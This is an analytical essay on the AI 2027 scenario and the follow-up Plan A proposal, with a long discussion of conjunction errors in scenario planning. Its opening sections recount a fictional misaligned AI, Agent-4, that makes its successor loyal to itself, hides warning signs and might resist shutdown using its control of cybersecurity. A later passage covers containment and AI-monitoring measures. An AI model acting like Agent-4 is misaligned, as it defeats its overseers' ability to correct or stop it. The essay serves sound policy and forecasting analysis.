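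In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear while the problem remains. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4. By November DeepCent has slipped to three months behind, and China's leader, afraid of both losing and misaligned AI, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause. In October the argument against stopping was that DeepCent was too close. Now OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race goes on.

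In the storyline, the rival, China, would have agreed to stop. It had already approached American diplomats about a treaty in August, but nothing came of it. That doesn't show that China would have stopped if OpenBrain had stopped alone, because a state that is losing a race has a reason to want everyone to pause together. But the committee never asks whether China would stop, although the answer could have changed its decision.

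In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain establishes that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. Humans keep control, but only a small number of them hold it. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

The writers produced the two endings differently, so comparing them does not show whether racing or slowing down works better. For the race ending, they followed what seemed most plausible at each step. They then wrote the slowdown ending by deciding that humans would stay in control and looking for the most likely route to that result. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of extinction from AI, found the slowdown ending unrealistic. The AI Futures Project now partly shares this doubt. Its *What Happens When Superhuman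 AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) calls it plausible that a model as capable and as misaligned as Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight". The shutdown is easier to believe if the committee decides without the model's knowledge and acts before it can respond, but Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity.

### How the dates have held up

The storyline's early dates have passed, so people can now check its predictions for them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group's August 2026 update put the figure at 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. *AI 2027 Tracker* (April 2026), an outside scorecard, followed 53 predictions and rated 14 confirmed, 13 ahead or on track, and four behind. A prediction rated "on track" has not yet come true.

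| Prediction | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | Mid-2025 | 80% in August 2025, 82% in late September |
| AI automates much of the coding at the leading company | Early 2026 | Broadly right |
| China merges its AI research into one state-led effort | From mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| China's best developer is about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About seven months |
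| The leader's security can stop crime syndicates and insiders | By mid-2026 | Probably not |
| One company leads its American rivals by 3–9 months | From late 2025 | Several companies compete for the lead |

The SWE-bench scores come from *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), and most of the other verdicts are the authors' own. They call their prediction about public concern over AI their biggest error, because results from the survey they chose to measure it have barely changed. According to a comment at Second Thoughts, apparently from one of the graders, AI companies' revenue has exceeded the prediction.

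By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their training, and the American and Chinese governments had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. These events have no counterpart in *AI 2027*, where no leading company pauses before the vote on Agent-4 and treaty talks never start.

The authors have moved their dates several times, first later and then earlier. In the storyline, an AI that can do the work of the best human coders, faster and cheaply, arrives in March 2027. When they published, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they thought it 50% likely) were later, and Lifland's was 2030. In July 2025 they pushed the forecast back by about a year and a half. By early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of late 2029 for a somewhat weaker milestone, an AI that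 a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. That spring he brought it forward to mid-2028. The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that in a late July interview Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for the automation of AI research.

These medians now apply only if AI advances as fast as the technology allows, with no pause or government intervention. A planner who expects either should use later dates.

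Kokotajlo also uses the storyline to make forecasts. He reasons that if events are following it at 75% of its speed, the programmer milestone comes in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This works only if the storyline is right about the course of events and wrong just about their speed. The table gives some reason to doubt that, because China has not centralised and the American industry has no clear leader, and both differences directly affect who could stop and who would carry on. The AI Futures Project has since written a variant in which OpenBrain has two American competitors, each one month behind it.

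AI 2027's good record on coding also gives little reason to trust its account of the committee's vote, because extending trends can't predict how ten people will vote. Its forecasts through the end of 2026 rest largely on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and its stated uncertainty grows sharply after that.

### Scenario scrutiny

After *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project began to use storylines to test policies as well as to make predictions. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes the method. The person proposing a policy writes a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. In equilibrium, each actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. If a company or government in the story is passing up an obvious advantage,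 the writer has to explain why or change the story.

Some proposals fail on the first question. "Beat China to AGI" leaves out the year or so in which America has AGI and China is still catching up. The writer Gwern, whom the project quotes, asks whether America would spend that time hacking Chinese AI programmes, lobbying the UN for a ban, selling China a licence, or simply enjoying the economic growth. Retraining displaced workers also fails, because an AI that can do all knowledge work can do many of the jobs they would retrain for, although retraining has helped after earlier waves of automation.

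The project also tests strict legal liability for AI developers against its scenario for the autumn of 2027, when OpenBrain is unsure about Agent-4 and DeepCent is two months behind. Liability may have prevented some risky public releases by then, but it does not stop OpenBrain from using Agent-4 internally. Internal use involves no customers who could sue, and OpenBrain fears losing to China more than it fears a lawsuit. The project accepts that liability could still help against other dangers, such as misuse, and asks its supporters to describe the future in which liability matters and say how likely that future is.

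The group used this method to find a mistake in its own plan. In a draft of what became Plan A, America and China agreed to pause before either had an AI that could match the best human coders. To meet the equilibrium test, the writers had to explain why neither country would cheat. Their answer was inspection, but much of the technology for inspecting the other side's data centres did not yet exist, so they added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it. That changed what they thought governments should be doing now, which an abstract call for "a verified pause" had not done.

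A reader objected to the equilibrium test, arguing that leaders such as Donald Trump act on ego or whim, so a writer who assumes states are rational will get them wrong. The test had already allowed for some of this, since actors can fail to follow their interests through ignorance or poor coordination as long as the scenario states the reason. That is a fair rule, but it doesn't help a writer predict what an impulsive leader will do.

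The project acknowledges several drawbacks. A scenario takes far longer to read than a list of principles. It is awkward to write in a story that the government nationalises AGI "with 38% probability", so readers cannot tell which parts are confident and which are guesses, or which details matter to the outcome and which are decoration. Writers can become surer of their views while staying confused about whatever they skipped. The project considers fixation on one storyline perhaps the biggest risk, partly because people judge events more likely when they can easily imagine them. It recommends writing many scenarios and preferring policies that work in most of them. It also claims only that a good proposal should pass the test, not that every proposal that passes is good.

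### The deal in Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A. In its storyline, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if no one acts, and the deal in Plan A delays it to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

The story begins in the late 2020s, when a series of alarming AI incidents convinces the American government that it has no control over events while the race continues. Washington proposes joint regulation to China. Chinese leaders share some of the fear and are losing the race, so an enforced tie suits them. Because neither side trusts the other, the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Scott Alexander, who helped write both storylines, describes the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) roughly as follows.

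1. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design them, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few factories can make them. The governments tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides check the shipments.
2. They locate the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Sales records lead to the rest.
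3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, which the other side's auditors can enter. Monitoring devices, which would take one or two years to get ready, show each government what the other's chips are doing.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable any AI may be, and raise it for both countries at the same time and rate. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still train and sell models, and people everywhere can use them.
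5. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant humans. They use AIs of that level to work on alignment until around 2040.

The long stop comes at that level because the authors think safeguards can still contain such systems. The data centres' outgoing connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search people for storage drives as they leave, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the authors would go beyond that level only once they had systems they could trust.

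The checking looks affordable. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the initial hardware would cost under $10 billion, and that checking would then add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

### The chips nobody finds

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. For the rest, it assumes the worst case, in which a government hides 1.5% of its computing power and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that this hidden project would need somewhat more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. If the deal starts around 2030, that period ends shortly after 2040, when the plan expects humanity to be ready to go ahead. A few years' delay in the alignment work, or a larger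 hidden share, would use up the margin.

A hidden project would quickly become tiny compared with the legal ones. In the plan, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so a hidden project that starts with 1.5% of the total and gets no new chips would have 0.015% in 2033 and about 0.00015% in 2040. But the plan also requires companies to publish their research on algorithms, which would give the hidden project better methods, and it could use the ones that the agreement forbids. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to restrict the spread of research instead. Kokotajlo replied that he was open to this if the political will appeared, but that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge risks and safety claims.

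The authors give a hidden project less than a 10% chance of winning and conclude that it would not be worth starting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog answered that China might simply want to slow America down, in which case signing a deal and cheating on it would benefit China even if the hidden project lost. That is partly right, since a hidden project costs little. But if China expects to gain from a tie, it also has something to lose from being caught by inspectors.

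Hidden chips are only one reason not to take too long. Chips and algorithms keep improving, until someone can train a dangerous model on equipment small enough to hide anywhere. Treaties also fail. Alexander points to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and to the American-Russian arms treaties, which held for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the people who proposed the agreement put the chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If the risk is the same every year, each extra year of caution carries a risk of just over 6%.

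Friedman also reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. Multiplying by the 52% chance that it lasts ten years gives about a 2–8% chance that a deal is signed and kept in good order for a decade. A plan can be worth recommending at those odds, but a developer deciding today whether to pause should not count on such a deal.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

If the deal collapsed, both countries would have far more computing power than when they signed it. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry tinder. He uses the project's own estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A 100-fold increase by 2033 would make it 25 times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year without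 the deal would take about two weeks. By 2040 it would be about 600 times faster and take less than a day. Several more countries and companies would also have the means to start one.

The plan relies on mutually assured compute destruction to enforce the agreement. America puts nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted messages from China. China puts its data centres in Canada, and its chips depend on messages from America. If either side breaks the agreement, the other stops sending messages and destroys the violator's data centres, without bombing the violator's home territory.

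Davidson doubts that this would happen quickly enough. A few days' delay in detecting a violation might be too long, and the violator could copy its models elsewhere and send troops to defend the buildings. He worries most about whether the other side would choose to retaliate. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a state from attacking, but here it protects the violator, because a state that destroys its rival's data centres must expect to lose its own.

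If America cheats in 2040, the figures Davidson takes from the plan give it 35% of the world's active computing power and China 20%. Both countries also have chips in storage, which the destruction would spare, and America holds 80% of these to China's 8%. By retaliating, China would therefore go from a bit more than half of America's computing power to a tenth of it. It would also have to destroy factories and robots, which by 2040 make up most of both economies, because otherwise the violator could rebuild quickly. China would do this only if it feared a hurried superintelligence more than it feared ruin and falling behind. On these figures, the plan's central threat does badly on the equilibrium test.

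One possible fix is to let a highly reliable AI system carry out the destruction without human approval. This makes the threat believable, but a false alarm would then cause an economic catastrophe. Friedman adds that two states with such valuable hostages might each be tempted to strike first in a crisis, and that Mongolia and Canada have interests of their own.

Davidson leans towards a different kind of slowdown, in which governments stop the growth of computing power and let algorithms improve slowly. That would leave much less computing power to fuel a sudden burst of AI progress. It also has serious drawbacks, because better algorithms leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do and may produce models whose reasoning people can't read. He isn't sure which version is safer. He argues for starting with limits on hardware because governments can lift them later, but would find it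 very hard to destroy existing data centres and factories. This argument seems right even if one doubts his other estimates. He remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

### Who gives up what

Plan A has America make only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends on. The president in Plan A quickly compels private laboratories, reorganises data centres and binds the country for a decade, although Congress controls the money, courts protect property and the Senate has to consent to treaties.

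The writers reasonably reply that the plan is advice to America, and an adviser has to describe what happens if the client follows the advice. Alexander thinks of the plan as a minimum standard, so anyone with another proposal has to show that it leads to a better outcome. This reply accounts for the president who signs the deal but not for later presidents, and a deal that runs from about 2030 to 2040 has to survive at least two presidential elections. A commenter on the announcement noticed another gap. If voters feared AI as much as they do in the story, a candidate could promise to take over the AI companies altogether, but the main storyline keeps them private.

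Friedman's other main point is that two governments can fear the same disaster and still disagree about who should end up stronger. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. If America kept a decisive lead, Beijing would see the agreement as containment. Inspectors can check whether a state is complying, but they can't resolve this disagreement over the terms.

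A simple calculation shows when this objection is decisive. Suppose the winner of a race gets 100, the loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. America wins 70% of the races that avoid catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, racing is worth 56 to America and 24 to China. A safe tie, with 50 for each, is therefore better than racing for China but worse for America. Both would gain from a deal that gave America between 56 and 76, but China would have to accept staying behind. Once the chance of catastrophe passes about 29%, America prefers the tie too. That threshold is lower if a catastrophe is worse than losing. Whether America would accept a tie therefore depends largely on how dangerous its officials believe the race to be, and technical work on verification doesn't settle that.

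Chinese leaders may not want a tie on these terms either. Friedman thinks they could fully understand the risk of superintelligence and still prefer their own weaker AI to a stronger shared one that brings foreign inspectors into sensitive sites. He would start with smaller measures, such as having the two countries notify each other about large projects, test jointly for a few catastrophic abilities, and exchange limited inspections for relief from chip controls. These measures are easier to agree to and to abandon, but they would not have stopped the race in *AI 2027*.

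### When officials explain the evidence away

*What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay that its author drafted with AI systems, argues that every check in the plan ends with a person who has to decide what a reading means. It bases this on the plan's appendix about how the plan might fail. In several of those failures, the monitoring works, but regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee, or decision-makers approve a safety case because they want their project to succeed. In another, a leader persuades himself that it is time to push ahead and dares the rest of the world to stop him.

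Supporters of the plan can answer that it relies on incentives rather than virtue, because leaders know they will lose their data centres if they cheat. That helps against deliberate cheating, if the other side really would destroy the data centres, but much less when an official honestly believes that a missing batch of chips is a bookkeeping error. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the related problem that the agreement has no way to settle a dispute short of destroying computers. Because the penalty is so drastic, officials on both sides have a strong reason to accept the innocent explanation.

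As a remedy, the essay proposes a public code of conduct that asks officials to tell the truth, take responsibility and repair harm. Most officials would sign it, and most of those who explained away the evidence would believe they had followed it. A range of smaller penalties would probably help more, because an inspector could then report a doubtful chip count without putting most of two economies at risk.

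## Why a coherent story seems more likely than it is

An official who explains away a missing batch of chips has usually found a story in which the gap is harmless, and believes it because the parts fit together. Planners can make the same mistake about the future. Suppose a developer's board is considering a six-month pause, and a memo argues against it with this sequence:

1. The rival learns of the pause.
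2. Its managers see a chance to win customers and no warning about their own model.
3. They get the chips they need to finish that model.
4. It matches the developer's model before the pause ends.
5. They release it.
6. It is less safe than the developer's model.
7. No government steps in.
8. The developer never regains its lead.

Any step in the memo may not happen, but each one makes the next easier to believe, so a board member could finish reading and think the outcome is almost certain.

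### Eight steps at 80%

Under the conjunction rule, two events together can't be more probable than either one alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)), because every future in which both happen is also one in which A happens. Adding a detail to a story therefore lowers its probability, or leaves it unchanged if the detail was certain anyway. The same detail often raises the story's narrative plausibility, which is how believable it seems because its parts fit together. The managers' motive in step 2 makes the release in step 5 easier to believe, but it also excludes every future in which they release for another reason.

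The probability of the whole memo is the probability of step 1, times the probability of step 2 given step 1, times the probability of step 3 given the first two, and so on. If each of these eight probabilities is 80%, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. At 70% each, it has about 6%. Even at 80% each, a board that finds every step likely should expect about an 83% chance that at least one fails.

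This calculation works whether or not the steps are independent, as long as each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People often estimate each step separately, and multiplying those estimates can give the wrong answer. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be determined or hesitant. Each step has a 95% chance if the rival is determined and a 65% chance if it is hesitant, and the steps are otherwise independent. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the steps now tend to succeed or fail together, so the whole memo has a probability of about 35%, twice the earlier figure. If the steps always occurred together, it would be 80%. One step can also make another less likely, for instance because a government is more likely to step in when the rival releases an unsafe model.

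The harm at the end of the memo may still be likely even if the exact sequence of events it describes is unlikely, because other events could lead to the same harm. For example, the rival might release a dangerous model without ever hearing about the pause. The board needs the total probability of the harm across every route, including those the memo leaves out.

### Why people rate the longer story higher

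In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often break the conjunction rule. They asked 171 students to rank what the police might conclude about Mr P., an importer with a conviction for smuggling. Half of the students saw a list that included "killed one of his employees", and 23% of them ranked this above his being a drug addict. The other half saw the same crime with a motive, which was to stop the employee talking to the police. In this group, 50% ranked the killing above drug addiction, although specifying the motive excludes killings for any other reason.

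An added detail misleads people more often when it seems connected to the rest of the story. When 115 students compared "Mr F. has had a heart attack" with "Mr F. has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58% wrongly chose the second as more probable. When the age belonged to an unrelated Mr G., only 29% of another group made the error.

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, mostly professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The average estimate for a 30% fall in American oil consumption was also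 higher when the question added a dramatic rise in oil prices, at 0.36% compared with 0.22%.

The two Poland figures differ by only a third of a percentage point, but the larger is more than three times the smaller, which matters when a board is weighing a small chance of catastrophe.

The experiment shows that the two groups' answers are inconsistent, but not which group was wrong. Perhaps the first group underestimated the danger because few of them thought of Poland. If so, the scenario helped the second group by reminding them of a real cause. A planner who sees estimates jump after a briefing should therefore ask whether people learned of a cause they hadn't considered or only heard a more convincing story.

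Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people finding it more natural to estimate how likely an effect is *given* its cause. If the Soviet Union invaded Poland, a break in relations would be fairly likely, and people let this higher figure raise their estimate for the two events together. Readers of the memo could make a similar mistake. A rival that already had a matching model would probably release it, and a reader who thinks so may forget to allow for the chance that the rival never develops one.

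### What people can easily imagine

*The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) proposed that people often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it happening. To study which details people readily change in imagination, Kahneman and Tversky told students about a Mr Jones, killed by a drugged driver at a junction, and asked how his family would complete the thought "If only...". In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and 33 of about 60 students changed the route. In the other he had taken his usual route but left work early, and only eight changed the route. Nobody wished that he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, though that would have saved him. People mostly replaced something unusual with what normally happened, and seldom added anything unusual.

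On this account, a good scenario leads to its ending without a step that feels strange. Kahneman and Tversky observed informally that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on its number of links. This would explain why the memo is convincing. Its weakest link has an 80% chance, so a reader who judges by that link will think the whole sequence is about 80% likely, when its actual probability is 17%.

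They also suggested two biases as hypotheses, because little research existed at the time. One is that people overestimate changes that come through dramatic events and underestimate slow ones. The plot of *AI 2027*, for example, depends on a leaked memo and a committee's vote, but a developer could also gradually lose its ability to pause as hospitals and ministries come to rely on its model.

The other is a bias towards outcomes with one plausible route and against outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. This is especially dangerous for plans, because each step looks sensible and each possible failure looks unlikely. Suppose a pause can go wrong in 20 independent ways, none of which makes a convincing story by itself. If each has a 5% chance, at least one will occur about 64% of the time.

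Tversky and Derek Koehler formally described a related effect in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people assign probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Each description has some support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is *s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)].

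Suppose a board member assigns a support of 3 to "the rival continues" and 2 to "the rival stops". The judged probability that the rival continues is then 3/5, or 60%. Now a colleague lists ways the rival might stop: after an incident of its own, on a regulator's order, for lack of chips, or because the developer's pause alarmed its managers. If the list raises the support for stopping to 4, the judged probability of continuing falls to 3/7, or 43%, although nobody has learned anything about the rival.

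Listing the ways an event could happen is called unpacking. Unlike adding a detail to a story, it leaves the event unchanged, so the probability should stay the same too. In the experiments behind the theory, people's probability judgments added up to about one when they considered two possibilities, but to more than one when they considered several. Karmarkar (2022) cites studies of unpacking in medicine, auditing, product failures and trial verdicts, where listing the causes of an outcome generally made it seem more likely. The effect can reverse if the listed examples are very unlikely.

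### Futures that add up to more than one

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected experts' political forecasts for almost 20 years, tested scenario exercises in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes one, from around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, about whether Canada would break up. The experts' probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1.0, as they should. Tetlock then divided these outcomes into many smaller scenarios, combining separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony, and asked for a probability for each. These probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

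Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but they did worst in this exercise, with an average total of 2.09.

Exercises like this usually end with participants adjusting their figures to add up to 100%, but that doesn't necessarily restore their original estimates. In an invented example, an expert starts with a 70% chance that Canada holds together and a 30% chance that it breaks up. After imagining many kinds of break-up, the expert gives them a combined 139% and leaves the other figure at 70%. Dividing both by the total of 209% gives a 67% chance of break-up, more than double the original estimate. In the real exercise, the foxes also ended with different estimates from the ones they started with, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

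According to LeCompte, the effect in *Expert Political Judgment* was stronger for specialists than for experts working outside their field, and stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity. More detail also made the effect stronger. This should worry anyone planning for AI, because the people who write and discuss AI scenarios are often open-minded specialists imagining enormous change.

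The evidence that the exercises reduced accuracy is limited. It comes from scenarios about Canada and, as economist Bryan Caplan notes in *Mind Wide Open* (Bet On It), the Japanese economy. Participants raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, but those events may still have been quite likely. The totals are stronger evidence, because probabilities that add up to 1.58 are wrong regardless of what happens.

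### Whether the subjects misread the question

Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the errors in this research do not violate probability theory. Some statisticians define probability only as the frequency of an outcome over many repetitions. On that definition, a break in relations in 1983 has no probability, so the forecasters in Istanbul violated no rule of probability. This objection is weaker for someone who must decide whether to pause, because the decision implies a probability anyway, as the expected-loss calculation showed.

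Another objection is that people may interpret the wording differently than researchers intend. The best-known problem in this literature describes Linda, whose personality fits a feminist much better than a bank teller. People tend to rank "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". They may take "probable" to mean something like "believable", or they may take "bank teller", next to the longer option, to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist.

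Showing the statements to separate groups rules out the possibility that people read the shorter one as excluding the added detail. In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Collins quotes results from a version in which 86 people each ranked five statements, including only one of the two about the bank teller. The feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.4, where 1 is most probable. The forecasters in Istanbul also saw only one version each. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that they therefore had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension but no invasion".

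Tversky and Kahneman designed a bet that didn't use the word "probable", to test whether that word was causing people's errors. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered people $25 if the sequence they chose came up within 20 rolls. The options included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, yet 65% of the 125 people who played for real money chose it. The extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die.

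However, the wording of a question affects how often people make this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. Of these students, 65% wrongly gave the second group a higher figure. When the question asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. When students also estimated how many were over 55 before they combined the two, the rate fell to 11%. People make fewer of these errors when they can picture individual cases, which gives Gigerenzer's side some support. Tversky and Kahneman chose their problems to produce errors, so their figures don't measure how often planners make them.

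### What an improbable scenario is good for

Defenders of scenario planning reply that scenarios are for exploring what could happen and shouldn't be judged by probability. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, bases this defence on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who measured uncertainty by how surprised a person would be if something happened. Unlike probabilities, degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a board might be equally unsurprised whether the rival stopped or continued. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, want planners to go beyond probability and plausibility when they assess risks.

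A board can reasonably use surprise to decide which futures to think about. But surprise isn't enough to decide whether to pause when pausing is the better choice in some unsurprising futures and not in others. The board then has to weigh those futures against each other, so it matters again if their probabilities add up to more than one.

Even an improbable scenario can justify preparation. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 3% chance that it will have to stop a model within an hour, that failing to stop it would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and that rehearsing would halve the loss. The rehearsal is then worth up to 15 units. A specific story about why the model has to stop may have a probability of one in a thousand, but this hardly matters if the same rehearsal would help whatever the reason for stopping. The story's probability matters more when preparing for it uses up something that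 another scenario would require, as when a developer gives up a pause to stay ahead of a rival.

Researchers have rarely measured whether scenario planning improves judgement, as Phadnis (2014) noted before presenting three field studies of how scenarios influence experts. The best evidence of a benefit concerns people's views of the past. After events, experts tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. In Tetlock's studies, scenarios about how things might have gone differently partly corrected those memories.

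Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* that many experts surprised themselves when they imagined what-if versions of history. But the more effort the experts put into imagining these versions, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them.

Training may also help. In a later forecasting tournament, some participants learned to develop scenarios and others learned probabilistic reasoning. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that the scenario training covered assumptions, driving forces, and best and worst cases, and taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%. Tetlock told Edge (2015) that about an hour of training improved forecasts by roughly 10%. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the scenario training.

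### Whether *AI 2027* persuades as a thriller

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the best-known complaint of this kind about an AI storyline. He likes the aim of getting people to prepare, but thinks the scenario relies on narrative technique where it should rely on forecasting. He compares the effect on readers to the Linda problem, in which people judge a detailed description more likely than a simpler one it includes. One technique he identifies is a switch from engineering to politics. Where readers might expect to learn how the AI system Agent-3 works, they learn that the president has seen it in a briefing. The president's reaction makes Agent-3 feel real without giving any reason to think someone could build it.

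Marcus then supposes that the story needs eight developments, each with a 5% chance, and multiplies the chances as if the developments were independent. The result is about 4 in 100 billion. He presents this as a rough illustration, but it depends almost entirely on those two assumptions. If the eight developments always occurred together, the probability would be 5%, more than a billion times higher. If they were independent but each had a 70% chance, as with the memo, it would be about 6%. His estimate also covers only one very specific ending, in which human-like pets replace humanity, and AI could escape human control in many other ways.

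Multiplying the steps' probabilities also counts a late step as a failed one. Marcus says that a missed date would delay the rest of the story. A developer would still need a plan for a story that came true two years late. Marcus doubted that agents would be truly advancing AI research by the end of 2025, and expected them to remain little more than demonstrations for years. But the story's prediction about coding in early 2026 proved broadly right. If one of eight independent steps, each with a 5% probability, comes true, the whole story becomes 20 times as probable. If the steps share a cause, the remaining seven are even more likely.

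Eli Lifland accepts that most of the story's details are unlikely. He told Filan, the host of AXRP, that the group tried to choose what it thought most likely for the main points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, and then had to fill in the rest. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI has in the story. The group wrote two endings partly to avoid seeming more confident than it was.

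Lifland also pointed out that a story made only of likely steps can be misleadingly calm. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of an extraordinary event. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include one, but the chance of at least one over three years is about 67%. He thinks the story may have needed more strange events, though each would have given critics something to attack.

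His account also supports part of Marcus's complaint. The group wanted a format that would feel more urgent than an abstract argument, and Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The plot depended on its dates, which made them harder to change than the numbers in the forecasts. Lifland said that moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the group made few such changes.

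The story also hides its authors' uncertainty by having the superhuman coder arrive in a specific month, March 2027. A review of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine gives two of the ranges that Lifland thought were 80% likely to contain the right answer. He estimated that AI would need between two weeks and 18 months to gain one of the skills behind the coder, and between one month and four years to become cheap and fast enough.

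### The curve behind the date

The more technical criticism concerns the models behind that date. One of them extends the trend in "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. When the model was published, time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. According to the Inference review, the model projected that the doubling would speed up so much that AI would go from four-hour tasks to tasks of two years and seven months during 2026. In working hours, that is about ten doublings, which would take about six years at seven months each.

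On a superexponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the last. If each takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first one, so the time horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. One argument for some acceleration is that an agent that can do one-hour tasks may be able to link three of them together without further training. The reviewer doubted that this would be so easy.

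titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the models at length. Much of the criticism concerned the lack of justification for this curve, according to *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique. Lifland checked titotal's article for factual errors before publication, agreed with some of its criticisms and released an updated model. titotal thought that the update dealt with some of the objections but that most still stood.

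In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi welcomed the critique but thought it required the models to match past data too closely in several places. Commenters on the LessWrong version argued about how far each side had relied on methods of persuasion that work equally well for true and false claims. *AI 2027* uses vivid prose, which is one such method. It also makes dated predictions, which work much less well for false claims because a wrong prediction embarrasses whoever made it.

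The pace of progress since publication has been much closer to the paper's view than to Marcus's, but that doesn't show that the paper uses the right curve.

Marcus also worries that stories like this speed up the race they warn against, by helping AI companies raise money and confirming the fears of hawks in both countries. This is a guess about how readers will react, but if officials in Washington and Beijing both believe a story about an unstoppable rival, each becomes less willing to pause, which makes the story more accurate.

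### Checks on a story

A board can write down its overall estimate before anyone reads the memo, then put a probability on each branch point. The health survey suggests asking for these as frequencies, such as "Of 100 futures in which the rival has a matching model, in how many does it release it?" Given Tetlock's results, a board that lists many branches should check that their probabilities add up to one. If the total is higher, the board should return to its first estimate and ask what it has learned since. Dividing every figure by the total can leave the distortion in place.

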